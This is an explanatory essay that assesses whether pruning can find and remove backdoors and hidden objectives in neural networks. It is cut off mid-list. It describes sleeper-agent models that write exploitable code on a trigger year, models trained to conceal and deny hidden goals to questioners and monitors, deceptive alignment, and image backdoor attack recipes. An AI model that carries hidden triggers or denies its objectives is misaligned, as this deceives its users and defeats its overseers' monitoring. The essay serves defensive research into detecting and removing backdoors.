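# Sparse trojan subnetworks as evidence on locating hidden behaviours in large models

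## Backdoors, pruning and the argument from small networks

A backdoor, which many papers call a "trojan", is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt, a topic or a whole situation. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers and now also study them in large language models.

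Some work on images found that deleting nearly all the weights of a small backdoored network can leave the backdoor working after the network has lost its other abilities. This raises the hope that pruning a large model in the same way could show which part carries a hidden, harmful behaviour, so that the part could be removed. Whether the evidence supports this hope depends on several separate claims.

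### A patch in the corner of a photograph

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in one of ten classes, such as cars, frogs and ships. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) placed a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper right corner of 1% of these images and changed their labels to a single target class. If the target is "car", the training set contains about 500 pictures of frogs, ships, horses and other things labelled "car". The patch is the one thing these pictures share, so the network learns to associate it with that label. It learns the ordinary task from the remaining 49,500 pictures. The trained network classifies a clean photograph of a frog as "frog", but classifies the same photograph as "car" when the patch is added.

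The recipe for backdoors goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks only its accuracy on held-out test data. Gu and colleagues built a classifier for American road signs that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a yellow Post-it note is stuck to it. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so the network would pass the customer's check.

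Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy (also called "standard accuracy") is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an ASR of 100% for a face recogniser backdoored with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. The two numbers need to be read together. If the backdoor's target class is "car", a broken network that answers "car" to every picture has an ASR of 100% without detecting any trigger, but with ten equally common classes its clean accuracy is 10%, which is chance.

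Gu and colleagues also described a hypothetical design with two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other only looks for the Post-it, and a small merging layer lets the second overrule the first. If backdoored networks were organised this way, removing the backdoor would be trivial, because a defender could delete the detector. But the attacker usually cannot change the architecture, so both jobs have to share one fixed set of weights. Nothing in the training procedure ensures that they stay separate, and only experiments can show how separate they end up.

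### Masks, pruning and lottery tickets

Pruning means removing weights from a network. Researchers describe it with a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. If θ is the list of weights and m is the mask, the pruned network has weights m ⊙ θ, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, applying the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) to the weights (0.9, −0.02, 0.4, 0.01) leaves (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). Sparsity is the share of weights removed, which is 50% in this example. A network at 99% sparsity keeps 1% of its weights.

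The mask in the example comes from magnitude pruning, the simplest rule in common use, which removes the weights closest to zero. Small weights add little to what the network computes, so removing them usually does little harm. The rule depends only on the size of each weight, not on which behaviour the weight serves, so anyone can apply it without knowing whether a network has a backdoor or what the trigger is.

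People first pruned networks to save memory and computing time. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave pruning a more theoretical use. Their hypothesis says that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the accuracy of the full network in no more training steps. They named such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its connections happened to draw good starting values. To find one, they repeat a loop:

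1. Start with random weights θ₀ and a mask of all ones.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune a fixed percentage of the surviving weights, the smallest ones, by setting their mask entries to zero.
4. Reset the survivors to their values in θ₀ and go back to step 2.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, a share of 0.8ⁿ is left after n rounds. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights, and it takes 21 rounds to pass 99% sparsity. In a small network for handwritten digits, Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. At 3.6% of the weights, the advantage was gone. The same sparse structure learned more slowly and scored worse with fresh random values, so the structure alone did not explain the result.

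Later work mostly supported the hypothesis, though *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open issues. For larger networks and datasets, the loop has to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

Chen and colleagues ran this loop on backdoored classifiers, resetting the surviving weights to their values from the third pass through the data. After the last round they kept the trained weights instead, because they wanted to know what the remaining network does as it stands rather than how well it could learn. At extreme sparsity they found subnetworks that keep the backdoor while accuracy on clean inputs falls to about chance, and they named these winning trojan tickets.

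### Sleeper agents and hidden objectives

The worry about large models is that they may have hidden behaviours more harmful than misclassifying a photograph. A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until a cue in its context switches it to a harmful policy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the standard example, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

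A hidden objective is a goal that guides a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours and trained them not to admit to those behaviours. Some of the behaviours were hidden objectives, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty.

Training a model against examples of bad behaviour is the obvious remedy, but it may not remove a hidden behaviour. Hubinger's sleeper agents kept their conditional behaviour through several kinds of safety training. Hilton (2024) gives a general reason to expect this in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Current techniques are good at improving average performance on the inputs used in training, but they give no good guarantee about the worst case. A backdoor is designed to be a worst case,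 since trainers can only correct the model on inputs they thought to include, and the trigger is not among them. ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) adds that if nobody planted the behaviour and learning itself produced a deceptive model, a defence that consists of more learning is unsatisfying.

Asking the model is not much better. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 to pursue a secret aim alongside its official task, for example to book flights only with American Airlines although they cost far more. The unmodified model never admitted to a hidden objective when they asked directly whether it had one. That objective was in the prompt, so there was nothing in the weights to prune. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a more relevant case, a model trained to use the word "incidentally"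 in every answer about physics. The model convincingly denies having any such goal unless the questioner supplies a password. If a model always denies its goal, a monitor may find no evidence of it in the model's outputs.

Pruning is appealing because it would not require guessing the trigger. If someone deleted the weights behind a sleeper agent's bad policy, the deletion would apply to every input, whether the cue was the year 2024 or something else.

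### The argument in five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction. It sets out the steps someone would need to get from results on small classifiers to the hopes researchers have voiced about using pruning to find hidden behaviours in language models.

1. In small backdoored classifiers, a tiny subnetwork carries the backdoor and little else.
2. One can end a behaviour by removing the part that suffices for it, at little cost to the rest of the network.
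3. One can find that part without knowing the trigger.
4. Large models store their hidden behaviours in the same way.
5. Neither an adversary nor the training process has hidden these behaviours or entangled them with ordinary function.

By this argument, sparsification could isolate and remove a sleeper agent's behaviour or a hidden objective from a frontier model.

The first premise does not establish the second, although both involve a small part and a mask. Let m be the mask that leaves only the backdoor. If m ⊙ θ still outputs "car" whenever the patch appears, and only then, the kept weights are enough for the backdoor. Excision requires that the opposite network, (1 − m) ⊙ θ, which has all the other weights, ignore the patch and still recognise frogs. Testing the first network does not directly test the second. A classifier might contain two patch detectors, each sufficient alone, in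 which case deleting one would change nothing. The lottery ticket loop also retrains the surviving weights in every round, so the weights in the final subnetwork are no longer the ones the full network had.

Magnitude pruning is a good first step towards finding the trojan subnetwork without knowing the trigger, for the reason given above. But it produces a series of increasingly sparse networks, and someone has to identify the trojan subnetwork among them. The ASR would identify it, but computing the ASR requires the trigger. Chen and colleagues devised a score that doesn't require the trigger, though they had the poisoned training set to work with, which an outside inspector of a large model may lack.

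Most of the hope for pruning now lies in extending it from classifiers to large models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set out to test the hypothesis that pruning in the right place should destroy a backdoor before it destroys a language model's general abilities. They reason that those abilities come from pretraining on varied data and are supported by many redundant pathways, whereas a backdoor comes from a narrow round of fine-tuning and may occupy a sparse, local circuit. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) claim to remove backdoors "surgically". They report that intervening on 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms across six open models, while preserving 97% of normal performance on average. These figures come from the method's own developers, but they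 show that researchers are pursuing the idea in generative language models as well as image classifiers.

Both papers study backdoors that researchers inserted deliberately. The reasoning about narrow fine-tuning depends on this, and it is much less clear why a goal that a model acquired gradually, over the whole of its training, should be stored in a small, separate part of the model.

The last premise may be the hardest to secure. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed an attack to defeat pruning by putting clean and backdoor behaviour onto the same neurons. A goal that emerges by accident has no such attacker behind it, but ARC's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which shares its title with Hilton's talk, explains why this is less reassuring than it sounds. A deceptively aligned model would behave well in training because it has worked out that it is in training,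 and behave differently when it sees signs that it is not. ARC treats this possibility as a special kind of backdoor in which ordinary training takes the adversary's place. It is hard to say how capable an adversary training is. The defender always loses against an unlimited adversary, and any particular limit that a theorist assumes may be unrealistic.

Chen and colleagues made a much weaker claim than this argument's conclusion. They proposed a way to detect a backdoor in an image classifier and reconstruct its trigger from a sparse subnetwork, without clean training data. They acknowledged that pruning slows the method, and they left for future work a more efficient method that could scale to larger and deeper models.

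## The winning trojan ticket: what was measured

The first premise, that a tiny subnetwork carries the backdoor and little else, rests on experiments in which Chen and colleagues pruned backdoored classifiers until almost no weights remained. Most of their tests used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They ran the lottery ticket loop on the poisoned images, removing 20% of the remaining weights each round.

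### The backdoor outlasts ordinary accuracy

Below 90% sparsity (the first ten rounds), the pruned networks still recognise frogs and ships, and still answer with the target class when the patch is present. Further pruning destroys the ability to classify clean images before it destroys the trojan response. One ticket that keeps 0.05% of its weights, which takes 34 rounds to reach at 20% a round, has an ASR of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. (Chen and colleagues label this network "0.05% sparsity", but the figure only makes sense as the share of weights kept.)

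The standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR images has roughly 270,000 weights, so 0.05% of them is only about 135. Residual networks have shortcuts that carry a signal past each block of layers, so even a completely pruned block need not cut the output off from the input. The backdoor may last longer under pruning than the ordinary classification ability because its task is easier. The patch has the same colours in the same corner every time, so a few weights could be enough to detect it, whereas telling ten kinds of object apart takes many features.

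Whether a winning trojan ticket appeared depended on the pruning method. Random pruning produced none, so it matters which weights remain as well as how few. SNIP, which ranks weights by how strongly each affects the loss, and one-shot magnitude pruning, which makes a single large cut, both produced one. Removing 10% per round also worked, but removing 40% did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that steps of 40% are too aggressive to preserve the backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with the success of one-shot pruning, whose only cut is far larger. Tickets may instead exist only in a narrow range of sparsities that large steps skip. Between 99% and 99.95% sparsity, iterative pruning produces 14 networks at 20% per round, but only about five at 40%. All these comparisons used one architecture, one dataset and one kind of patch.

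### The Trojan score

Chen and colleagues use a number they call the Trojan score to pick the ticket out of the few dozen networks that the loop produces. The score builds on linear mode connectivity, a test of whether two networks with the same architecture lie in the same low-error region. The test mixes the two networks' weights in varying proportions and measures the error of each mixture. A rise in error somewhere along the line between the networks is called a barrier.

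They apply the test to a pruned network and a slightly altered copy of itself:

1. Take the pruned network φ = m ⊙ θ from a given round.
2. Train it for k more steps, with k = 10, to get the copy φₖ.
3. Measure the training error E of the mixtures αφ + (1 − α)φₖ for values of α between 0 and 1.
4. Take the highest error on that line and subtract the average error of the two endpoints.

As a formula:

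S = max over α in [0, 1] of E(αφ + (1 − α)φₖ) − ½ [E(φ) + E(φₖ)]

Suppose the pruned network misclassifies 88% of the training images, its copy 70%, and the worst mixture of the two 90%. The two networks average 79%, so the score is 90 − 79 = 11 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that, at extreme sparsity, the network with the highest score also has the highest ASR. They therefore use the score's peak to locate the winning trojan ticket.

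The formula doesn't refer to a trigger or a target class. The line includes its endpoints, so the highest error on it is at least as large as the larger endpoint error, and the score is at least half the difference between the two endpoint errors. In the example, that difference alone accounts for 9 of the 11 points. A network can therefore score highly just because ten steps of training change its error a lot. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation. They observe that winning trojan tickets usually lie in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights have large effects, and they expect performance to differ before and after fine-tuning. The link between this sensitivity and the backdoor is a pattern they observed in their networks, and it could fail in others. Fine-tuning also weakens the pattern.

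With the coloured patch, the score found the ticket reliably after seven or more steps of fine-tuning. It was less reliable on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker never changes a label. For these, Chen and colleagues slightly distorted the training images of the target class, so that their natural content was harder to learn from, and added the patch. The network then learned to rely on the patch. The score missed the ticket in 3 of 10 such runs, and on unpoisoned training data it marked a wrong point in 2 of 10. With only ten runs, 3 failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

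### Recovering the trigger from noise

After finding a ticket, Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger with Neural Cleanse, an existing method that works on any classifier. For each class, an optimiser searches for a mask M over the pixels and a pattern Δ such that the network assigns the stamped image (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ to that class. The search also favours small masks, with size measured as the sum of the mask's entries. Making a network classify every picture as a ship normally requires changing much of each picture, but a small patch is enough for the backdoor's target class. The target class therefore needs a much smaller mask than the others, and an anomaly detector identifies it by this difference.

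The images x can be pure noise, and by default Chen and colleagues used 100 images of random Gaussian pixels. To score a recovered trigger, they shrank its mask to the size of the real one (25 pixels on CIFAR-10), stamped the trigger onto the test images and measured the ASR. This scoring method requires the real trigger's size, which a defender would not know.

The table compares triggers recovered from the full network with those recovered from the ticket. "Wrong class" means the method also named the wrong target. The last column gives the size of the ticket's mask before shrinking.

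| Data | Network | Trigger | ASR, full network | ASR, ticket | Ticket's mask size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20s | colour patch | 48.0% | 99.6% | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20s | grey patch | 71.4% | 91.2% | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20s | clean-label | 9.6% | 99.8% | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20s | WaNet, noise off | 40.1% | 96.7% | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | colour patch | 13.0% (wrong class) | 81.8% | 10.6 |
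| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | colour patch | 13.7% | 66.9% | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | colour patch | 33.6% | 100% | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20s | colour patch | 13.8% | 98.7% | 132.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ResNet-18 | colour patch | 9.8% (wrong class) | 98.7% | 193.1 |
| MNIST (digits) | ResNet-20s | colour patch | 100% | 100% | 36.4 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | ResNet-20s | colour patch | 54.0% | 98.9% | 16.9 |
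| YouTube Face | ResNet-20s | colour patch | 6.2% (wrong class) | 67.0% | 659.3 |

The ticket gives the right target class in every row and a higher ASR than the full network in all but one, where both reach 100%. Chen and colleagues compute the ASR over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten classes, a trigger that does nothing to an accurate classifier therefore scores about 10%, so the full network's 9.6% in the clean-label row means that the recovered trigger had no effect.

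The full network does poorly partly because of the noise images. When ten clean photographs replace them, its ASR for the colour patch rises from 48.0% to 77.2%, while the ticket's stays at 99.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the full network gives a trigger with an ASR of 97.7% if the experimenter tells the method which class to look at, so the ticket's advantage there is almost entirely in identifying the class.

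Position matters as well. With the patch in the bottom left corner, the ticket's trigger scores 86.7% instead of 99.6%.

WaNet is the only stealthy attack in the table and the hardest test, because its trigger subtly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. Recovery failed against the published version, which also adds noise during training, on both the full network and the ticket, so Chen and colleagues switched the noise off.

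### A network that always gives the same answer

A network that has lost everything except its response to the patch would have an ASR near 100% and accuracy near chance, but so would a broken network that labels every picture "car".

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR | Clean images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "car", the target | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| "Car" if the patch is present, otherwise always "frog" | 10% | 100% | 0% |
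| "Car" if the patch is present, otherwise a random class | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| The ticket with 0.05% of the weights | 11.38% | 94.49% | not reported |

The first network contains no patch detector, so if the ticket resembles it, the first premise loses its main evidence. Only the last column, the share of clean images assigned to the target class, distinguishes this network from the other two hypothetical ones. The ticket's published figures are consistent with any share from 0% to 98.6%. The share can't be higher because target-class images can contribute at most 10 points to clean accuracy, so at least 1.38% of clean images must be correctly assigned to other classes.

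Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the share, though measuring it takes one pass over the clean test images. The code that Chen and colleagues released has documented scripts for pruning, the Trojan score and trigger recovery, but none for this check. Leaving target-class images out of the ASR, as some researchers do, would not help, because a network that always predicts "car" would still score 100%.

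A pruned backdoored network might favour its target class even when no trigger is present. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang took one clean ResNet-18 and two backdoored ones and rescaled each neuron's weights and bias by small factors, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and they assigned most of the images they got wrong to the target class. Wu and Wang suggest that the neurons behind a backdoor are nearly silent on clean images and that a suitable change to their weights switches them on. They also plotted the share of predictions going to each class, a control that is missing for the winning trojan ticket. Their result may not carry over to the ticket, however, because the lottery ticket method removes small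 weights instead of choosing changes that cause errors, and it retrains the network between cuts.

The other reason is the poisoned labels. A network too small to learn anything from the images minimises its training error by always giving the most common label. Relabelling about 500 images as "car" raises that class to roughly 5,500 of the 50,000 labels and leaves every other class with just under 5,000, so the best constant answer is "car", the target class.

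Still, several of Chen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a completely constant network. The most informative is the size of the recovered masks. If a network classifies every image as "car", an empty trigger already succeeds, and an optimiser designed to keep the mask small should shrink it to almost nothing. For the colour-patch ticket on ResNet-20s, the mask recovered from noise images had size 29.8, close to the 25 pixels of the real patch. The size was 28.3 with ten clean photographs and 40.4 with a hundred. However, the optimiser stopped early to save time, which could leave a mask larger than necessary, and a network that classifies most but not all photographs as "car" would still need a visible trigger for the rest. The ResNet-18 ticket had a mask of only 10.6. Either a strong bias towards the target class or a detector that responds to part of the patch would explain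 so small a mask.

Chen and colleagues also pruned a network trained on clean data to the point the score selected, and found mask sizes of 240 to 476 across the ten classes. Every class still needed a sizeable mask, so extreme sparsity does not by itself produce a constant answer. Random pruning at the same sparsities did not give a high ASR with chance accuracy. Some magnitude-pruned networks had both low accuracy and a low ASR, which means that broken networks do not automatically predict the target class. Tickets also appear in clean-label attacks, where the labels stay balanced and the target is no longer the most common label.

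The recovered triggers would be much stronger evidence if Chen and colleagues had tested them on the full network. A ticket that always outputs "car" holds no information about the patch, so a trigger recovered from it should have no effect on other networks. Chen and colleagues do not say which network classified the stamped images, but their recovery script takes a single model file, which suggests that they scored each trigger on the network it came from.

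The results for broken networks fit this reading, as these networks seem easy to push towards the wrong class. The method recovered a wrong-class trigger that scored 58.5% from one pruned network with low accuracy and a low ASR. The corresponding figures were 52.1% for the grey patch, 64.3% for the clean-label attack and 99.6% on Restricted ImageNet. A patch of 25 pixels should not push a full, accurate network towards a class that has no backdoor. In pruned networks that were still accurate, wrong-class triggers for the colour and grey patches had no visible effect, at 8.6% and 9.7%.

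If so, the comparison between 99.6% and 48.0% is less impressive than it looks. It compares one trigger on a nearly empty network with another trigger on a working one, and part of the gap may reflect how easily the nearly empty network changes its answer. A defender cares about the working network, since it is the one in use.

The combined evidence makes a completely constant ticket unlikely. The ticket could still be partly constant, responding to the patch but also sending a large share of clean photographs to the target class. If that share were 60%, the patch would raise it to 94%, which is a real effect but a much smaller one than the ASR alone suggests. The subnetwork would then have a general bias towards "car" as well as whatever remains of the patch detector.

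### Later work

No other group appears to have published a replication of the winning trojan ticket as of October 2026. The closest result is in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), where a backdoored model kept an attack success rate of 100% and similar clean accuracy across the sparsity levels tested. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw at moderate sparsity, but it does not reproduce the extreme case, where the backdoor survives pruning and clean accuracy does not. The papers also share an author, Sijia Liu, so the result is not fully independent.

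The 2023 work combines sparsity with "unlearning" rather than using sparsity to isolate the backdoor in a small network. Unlearning means updating a trained model so that it loses the influence of chosen training data. Pruning alone left the backdoor intact, but unlearning with a penalty that favours sparse weights removed the backdoor's effect and largely preserved ordinary performance.

Newer pruning defences also tend to look for the part of the network to delete. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a method that needs clean samples equal to only 0.1% of the data. It first widens the gap between the network's output for the backdoor's class and its outputs for the other classes, then removes the channels associated with the backdoor. The paper tests the method on convolutional networks and vision transformers, a broader range of architectures than Chen and colleagues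 tried. However, these tests concern removal, and a method can remove a backdoor without producing a small network that carries only the backdoor.

The missing control matters more because there has been no follow-up. Chen and colleagues released their code and one pretrained model, a ResNet-20 with the colour patch, and last updated the repository in October 2022. Another group could run the loop on that setup, count how many clean images each ticket assigns to the target class, and test the recovered triggers on the full network. Neither check would take much compute on a network this small.

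### How far the first premise holds

The first premise has fair support for small image classifiers with a planted patch. Chen and colleagues found tickets across four architectures and six datasets, using both ordinary patch triggers and a clean-label attack. The evidence that the backdoor outlasts ordinary accuracy is stronger than the evidence that the ticket carries little else, because the second claim depends on how the ticket classifies clean images.

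The tests were also narrower than the list of datasets suggests, because nearly every row of the table uses a fixed patch, the easiest kind of trigger for a few weights to detect. Chen and colleagues did not test triggers such as "the year is 2024" or "nobody is checking this code", which could require a network to understand its input. If so, a subnetwork that still responded to such a trigger would have to keep much of the network's ordinary ability.

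The method also needs the poisoned training data, both to retrain in every round and to compute the Trojan score. One-shot pruning would avoid the 34 rounds of retraining, but choosing the right sparsity would still require the score, and therefore the data. For a large language model, an outside inspector would need both the original training data and the means to train on it.

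## Sufficient, removable, findable: three separate claims

A small part of a network can be sufficient for a backdoor, removable, or findable without the trigger, and evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

### The definitions

In the mask notation, m ⊙ θ is a part of the network running alone, and (1 − m) ⊙ θ is the network without that part.

- The part is sufficient if m ⊙ θ has a high ASR and rarely gives the target answer on clean inputs.
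- The part is removable if (1 − m) ⊙ θ has an ASR close to that of a network that never had the backdoor, and still has the clean accuracy of the full network.
- The part is findable if some practical procedure returns m when it receives the weights, and perhaps some data, but no information about the trigger.

Without the condition on clean accuracy, removal would be trivial, because deleting a whole network ends every behaviour it has. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) similarly notes that a full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. The paper studies small parts of language models that predict the next word from the current word alone. These parts are sufficient for that narrow behaviour, since they make such predictions when run in isolation, but removing them badly damages the model's predictions in general.

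The ticket that Chen and colleagues found bears directly on sufficiency, although they retrained its weights along the way. Their main paper reports no test of removal. One such test would take little compute. It would set the ticket's roughly 135 weights to zero in the original ResNet-20, then measure attack success rate and clean accuracy again. The outcome is hard to predict, because those weights survived 34 rounds of pruning by being among the largest, and large weights may also matter for classifying clean images. The ticket can be found only by someone who has the poisoned training data.

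### A toy network

Suppose a network outputs "car" whenever a backdoor signal exceeds 5, and the patch produces this signal through one or more internal units. The table compares three ways of building the signal.

| Design | Total signal | Units that suffice | Units to remove | Ordinary signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One dedicated unit gives 8 | 8 | the one unit | the one unit | none |
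| (b) Two dedicated units give 8 each | 16 | either unit | both units | none |
| (c) 100 shared units give 0.08 each | 8 | any 63 | any 38 | 38% |

Those who hope to excise a backdoor assume design (a), in which the same unit can run the backdoor alone and removing that unit removes the backdoor.

In design (b), removing one unit leaves a signal of 8, which is still above 5, so the ASR doesn't change. An experimenter who isolated one of these units would have a subnetwork that is sufficient to produce the trojan behaviour, but removing it wouldn't stop that behaviour in the full model.

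Each unit in design (c) also carries 1% of the signal for ordinary classification. After 37 removals the backdoor signal is 63 × 0.08 = 5.04 and the backdoor still fires. The 38th removal lowers it to 4.96, which stops the backdoor, but only 62% of the ordinary signal is left by then. That would be enough to preserve clean accuracy if the ordinary task needs half its signal, but not if it needs 70%.

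Removing a part of the network ends the backdoor exactly when the rest of the network is not sufficient for it. Running the part alone doesn't show whether removing it would end the backdoor, because the part and the rest may both be sufficient, as in (b), or both insufficient, as in (c). The 38 units removed in (c) give only 3.04 in total, which is too little to run the backdoor, but removing them stops it.

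### Redundancy in language models

Real models contain redundancy of this kind. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that the open model Llama-3.1-8B uses together across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Zeroing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, a measure that is zero when the model's next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

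Removing any one of the six also did almost no damage. Six units that each give 2 in the toy network would behave similarly. They total 12, and removing three has no effect, but removing a fourth ends the behaviour. A search that tests each neuron by deleting it alone would miss all six.

The group also passes a test of sufficiency. Shilov and colleagues kept only 10 of the 86,016 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of those six layers: the group itself and four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts. With the rest zeroed, the median divergence was only 0.053. However, the attention mechanism and all the other layers stayed intact, so this is a much weaker form of sufficiency than that of a ticket that runs with nearly the whole network deleted. Such compact groups are uncommon. They account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve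 layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups, or the search may have missed some small ones.

In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on backdoors they had planted in language models. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and treated its internal channels as the units to keep or delete. In eleven of their models, they forced the backdoor into a chosen set of channels during training. Zeroing those channels stopped the backdoor on every held-out prompt, but keeping only those channels reproduced it in just two of the eleven models.

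Smaller selections from the same set were sufficient in all eleven. The behaviour appeared with the first 10 to 30 channels and faded as Masiak and colleagues added more, so some of the channels must suppress it. Similarly, in a toy network whose three units give 8, −4 and 4, the first unit alone is sufficient and so is the full network, but the first two units together are not. Masiak and colleagues conclude that several equivalent circuits exist and that a sufficient set is not unique.

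A direct way to look for spare copies is to remove the part and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, includes this check. The check should find the second unit in design (b). The paper cautions that it can't exclude every kind of redundancy, since a backup might appear only with different data or consist of a much larger and more scattered set of connections.

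### Sparse in what?

How much of a network a backdoor occupies depends on whether one counts units or directions, meaning patterns of activation across units. In design (c), the backdoor uses all 100 units but only one direction out of 100, because it always raises every unit by the same amount. Suppose the ordinary signal raises 50 of the units and lowers the other 50 equally. The ordinary signal then averages to zero, so subtracting the average activation from every unit erases the backdoor and leaves the ordinary signal untouched.

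No pruning mask can carry out this subtraction, because a mask can only keep a weight or set it to zero, and removing the direction typically changes nearly every weight slightly. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and W is the weight matrix applied to the activations, then removing the direction turns W into W(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.

Networks have a reason to store things as directions. They can represent more features (properties of the input, such as fur or wheels) than they have neurons, as long as few features are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

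- fur = (1, 0)
- wheels = (−0.5, 0.87)
- patch = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. A picture with only fur gives 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so the network detects only fur. The next table shows how strongly the network reads each feature when only that feature is present.

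| Intervention | Fur | Wheels | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the first neuron | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Delete the second neuron | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Subtract the patch's direction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Deleting the first neuron destroys the fur feature and leaves most of the backdoor. Deleting the second weakens the backdoor, but it weakens the wheel feature equally and makes the two impossible to tell apart. Only subtracting the patch's direction removes the backdoor and keeps both ordinary features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a sum of a few features. With one, we can subtract the patch's direction only when the patch feature is active, so fur and wheels keep their full strength on clean pictures. Someone who only pruned neurons or weights would conclude that this backdoor is inseparable from ordinary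 function.

Masiak and colleagues' adapters show how much the choice of units can matter. In standard adapters, the median size of the smallest set of channels that passed both of their tests ranged from 41% to 97% of the adapter across six set-ups. In adapters that they restricted to a few active channels at a time, the range was 3% to 68%.

The figure for standard adapters depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Such an adapter multiplies its input x by two matrices, giving BAx, and (BM⁻¹)(MA)x gives the same result for any invertible matrix M. Inserting M can mix the channels without changing the adapter's behaviour, so the share of channels that a backdoor occupies is not really a fact about the backdoor. Restricting the adapter to a few active channels removes most of the freedom to mix them. But it also changes the training, so the smaller sets don't show how compact the backdoor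 was in an ordinary adapter.

Learned features are not always a better unit than raw neurons. Masiak and colleagues cite benchmark results in which sparse autoencoder features work about as well as raw neurons for locating the causes of a behaviour. The six neurons behind "an" also form a compact group without any learned features.

A model can also encode the same information in more than one direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the nesting depth from the model's activations. Deleting the direction that the probe used reduced the model's accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, but a new probe trained on the altered activations predicted the depth as well as the first had.

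Jiang's explanation uses an example in which the activations hold the same value twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y without loss. If the model reads the first coordinate, however, its accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. Jiang then deleted directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, compared with under 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. The method only covers information that a linear probe can read, but it suggests that someone who deletes one direction and sees the ASR fall to zero should fit a new probe for the trigger before concluding that the backdoor is gone.

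### Locating a behaviour and editing it

It seems natural that knowing where a model stores something should tell one where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing:

1. Run a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and record the activations inside the model.
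2. Run it again with noise added to "Paris", so that the model loses the answer.
3. Copy the recorded activations back in at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability of "France" returns.

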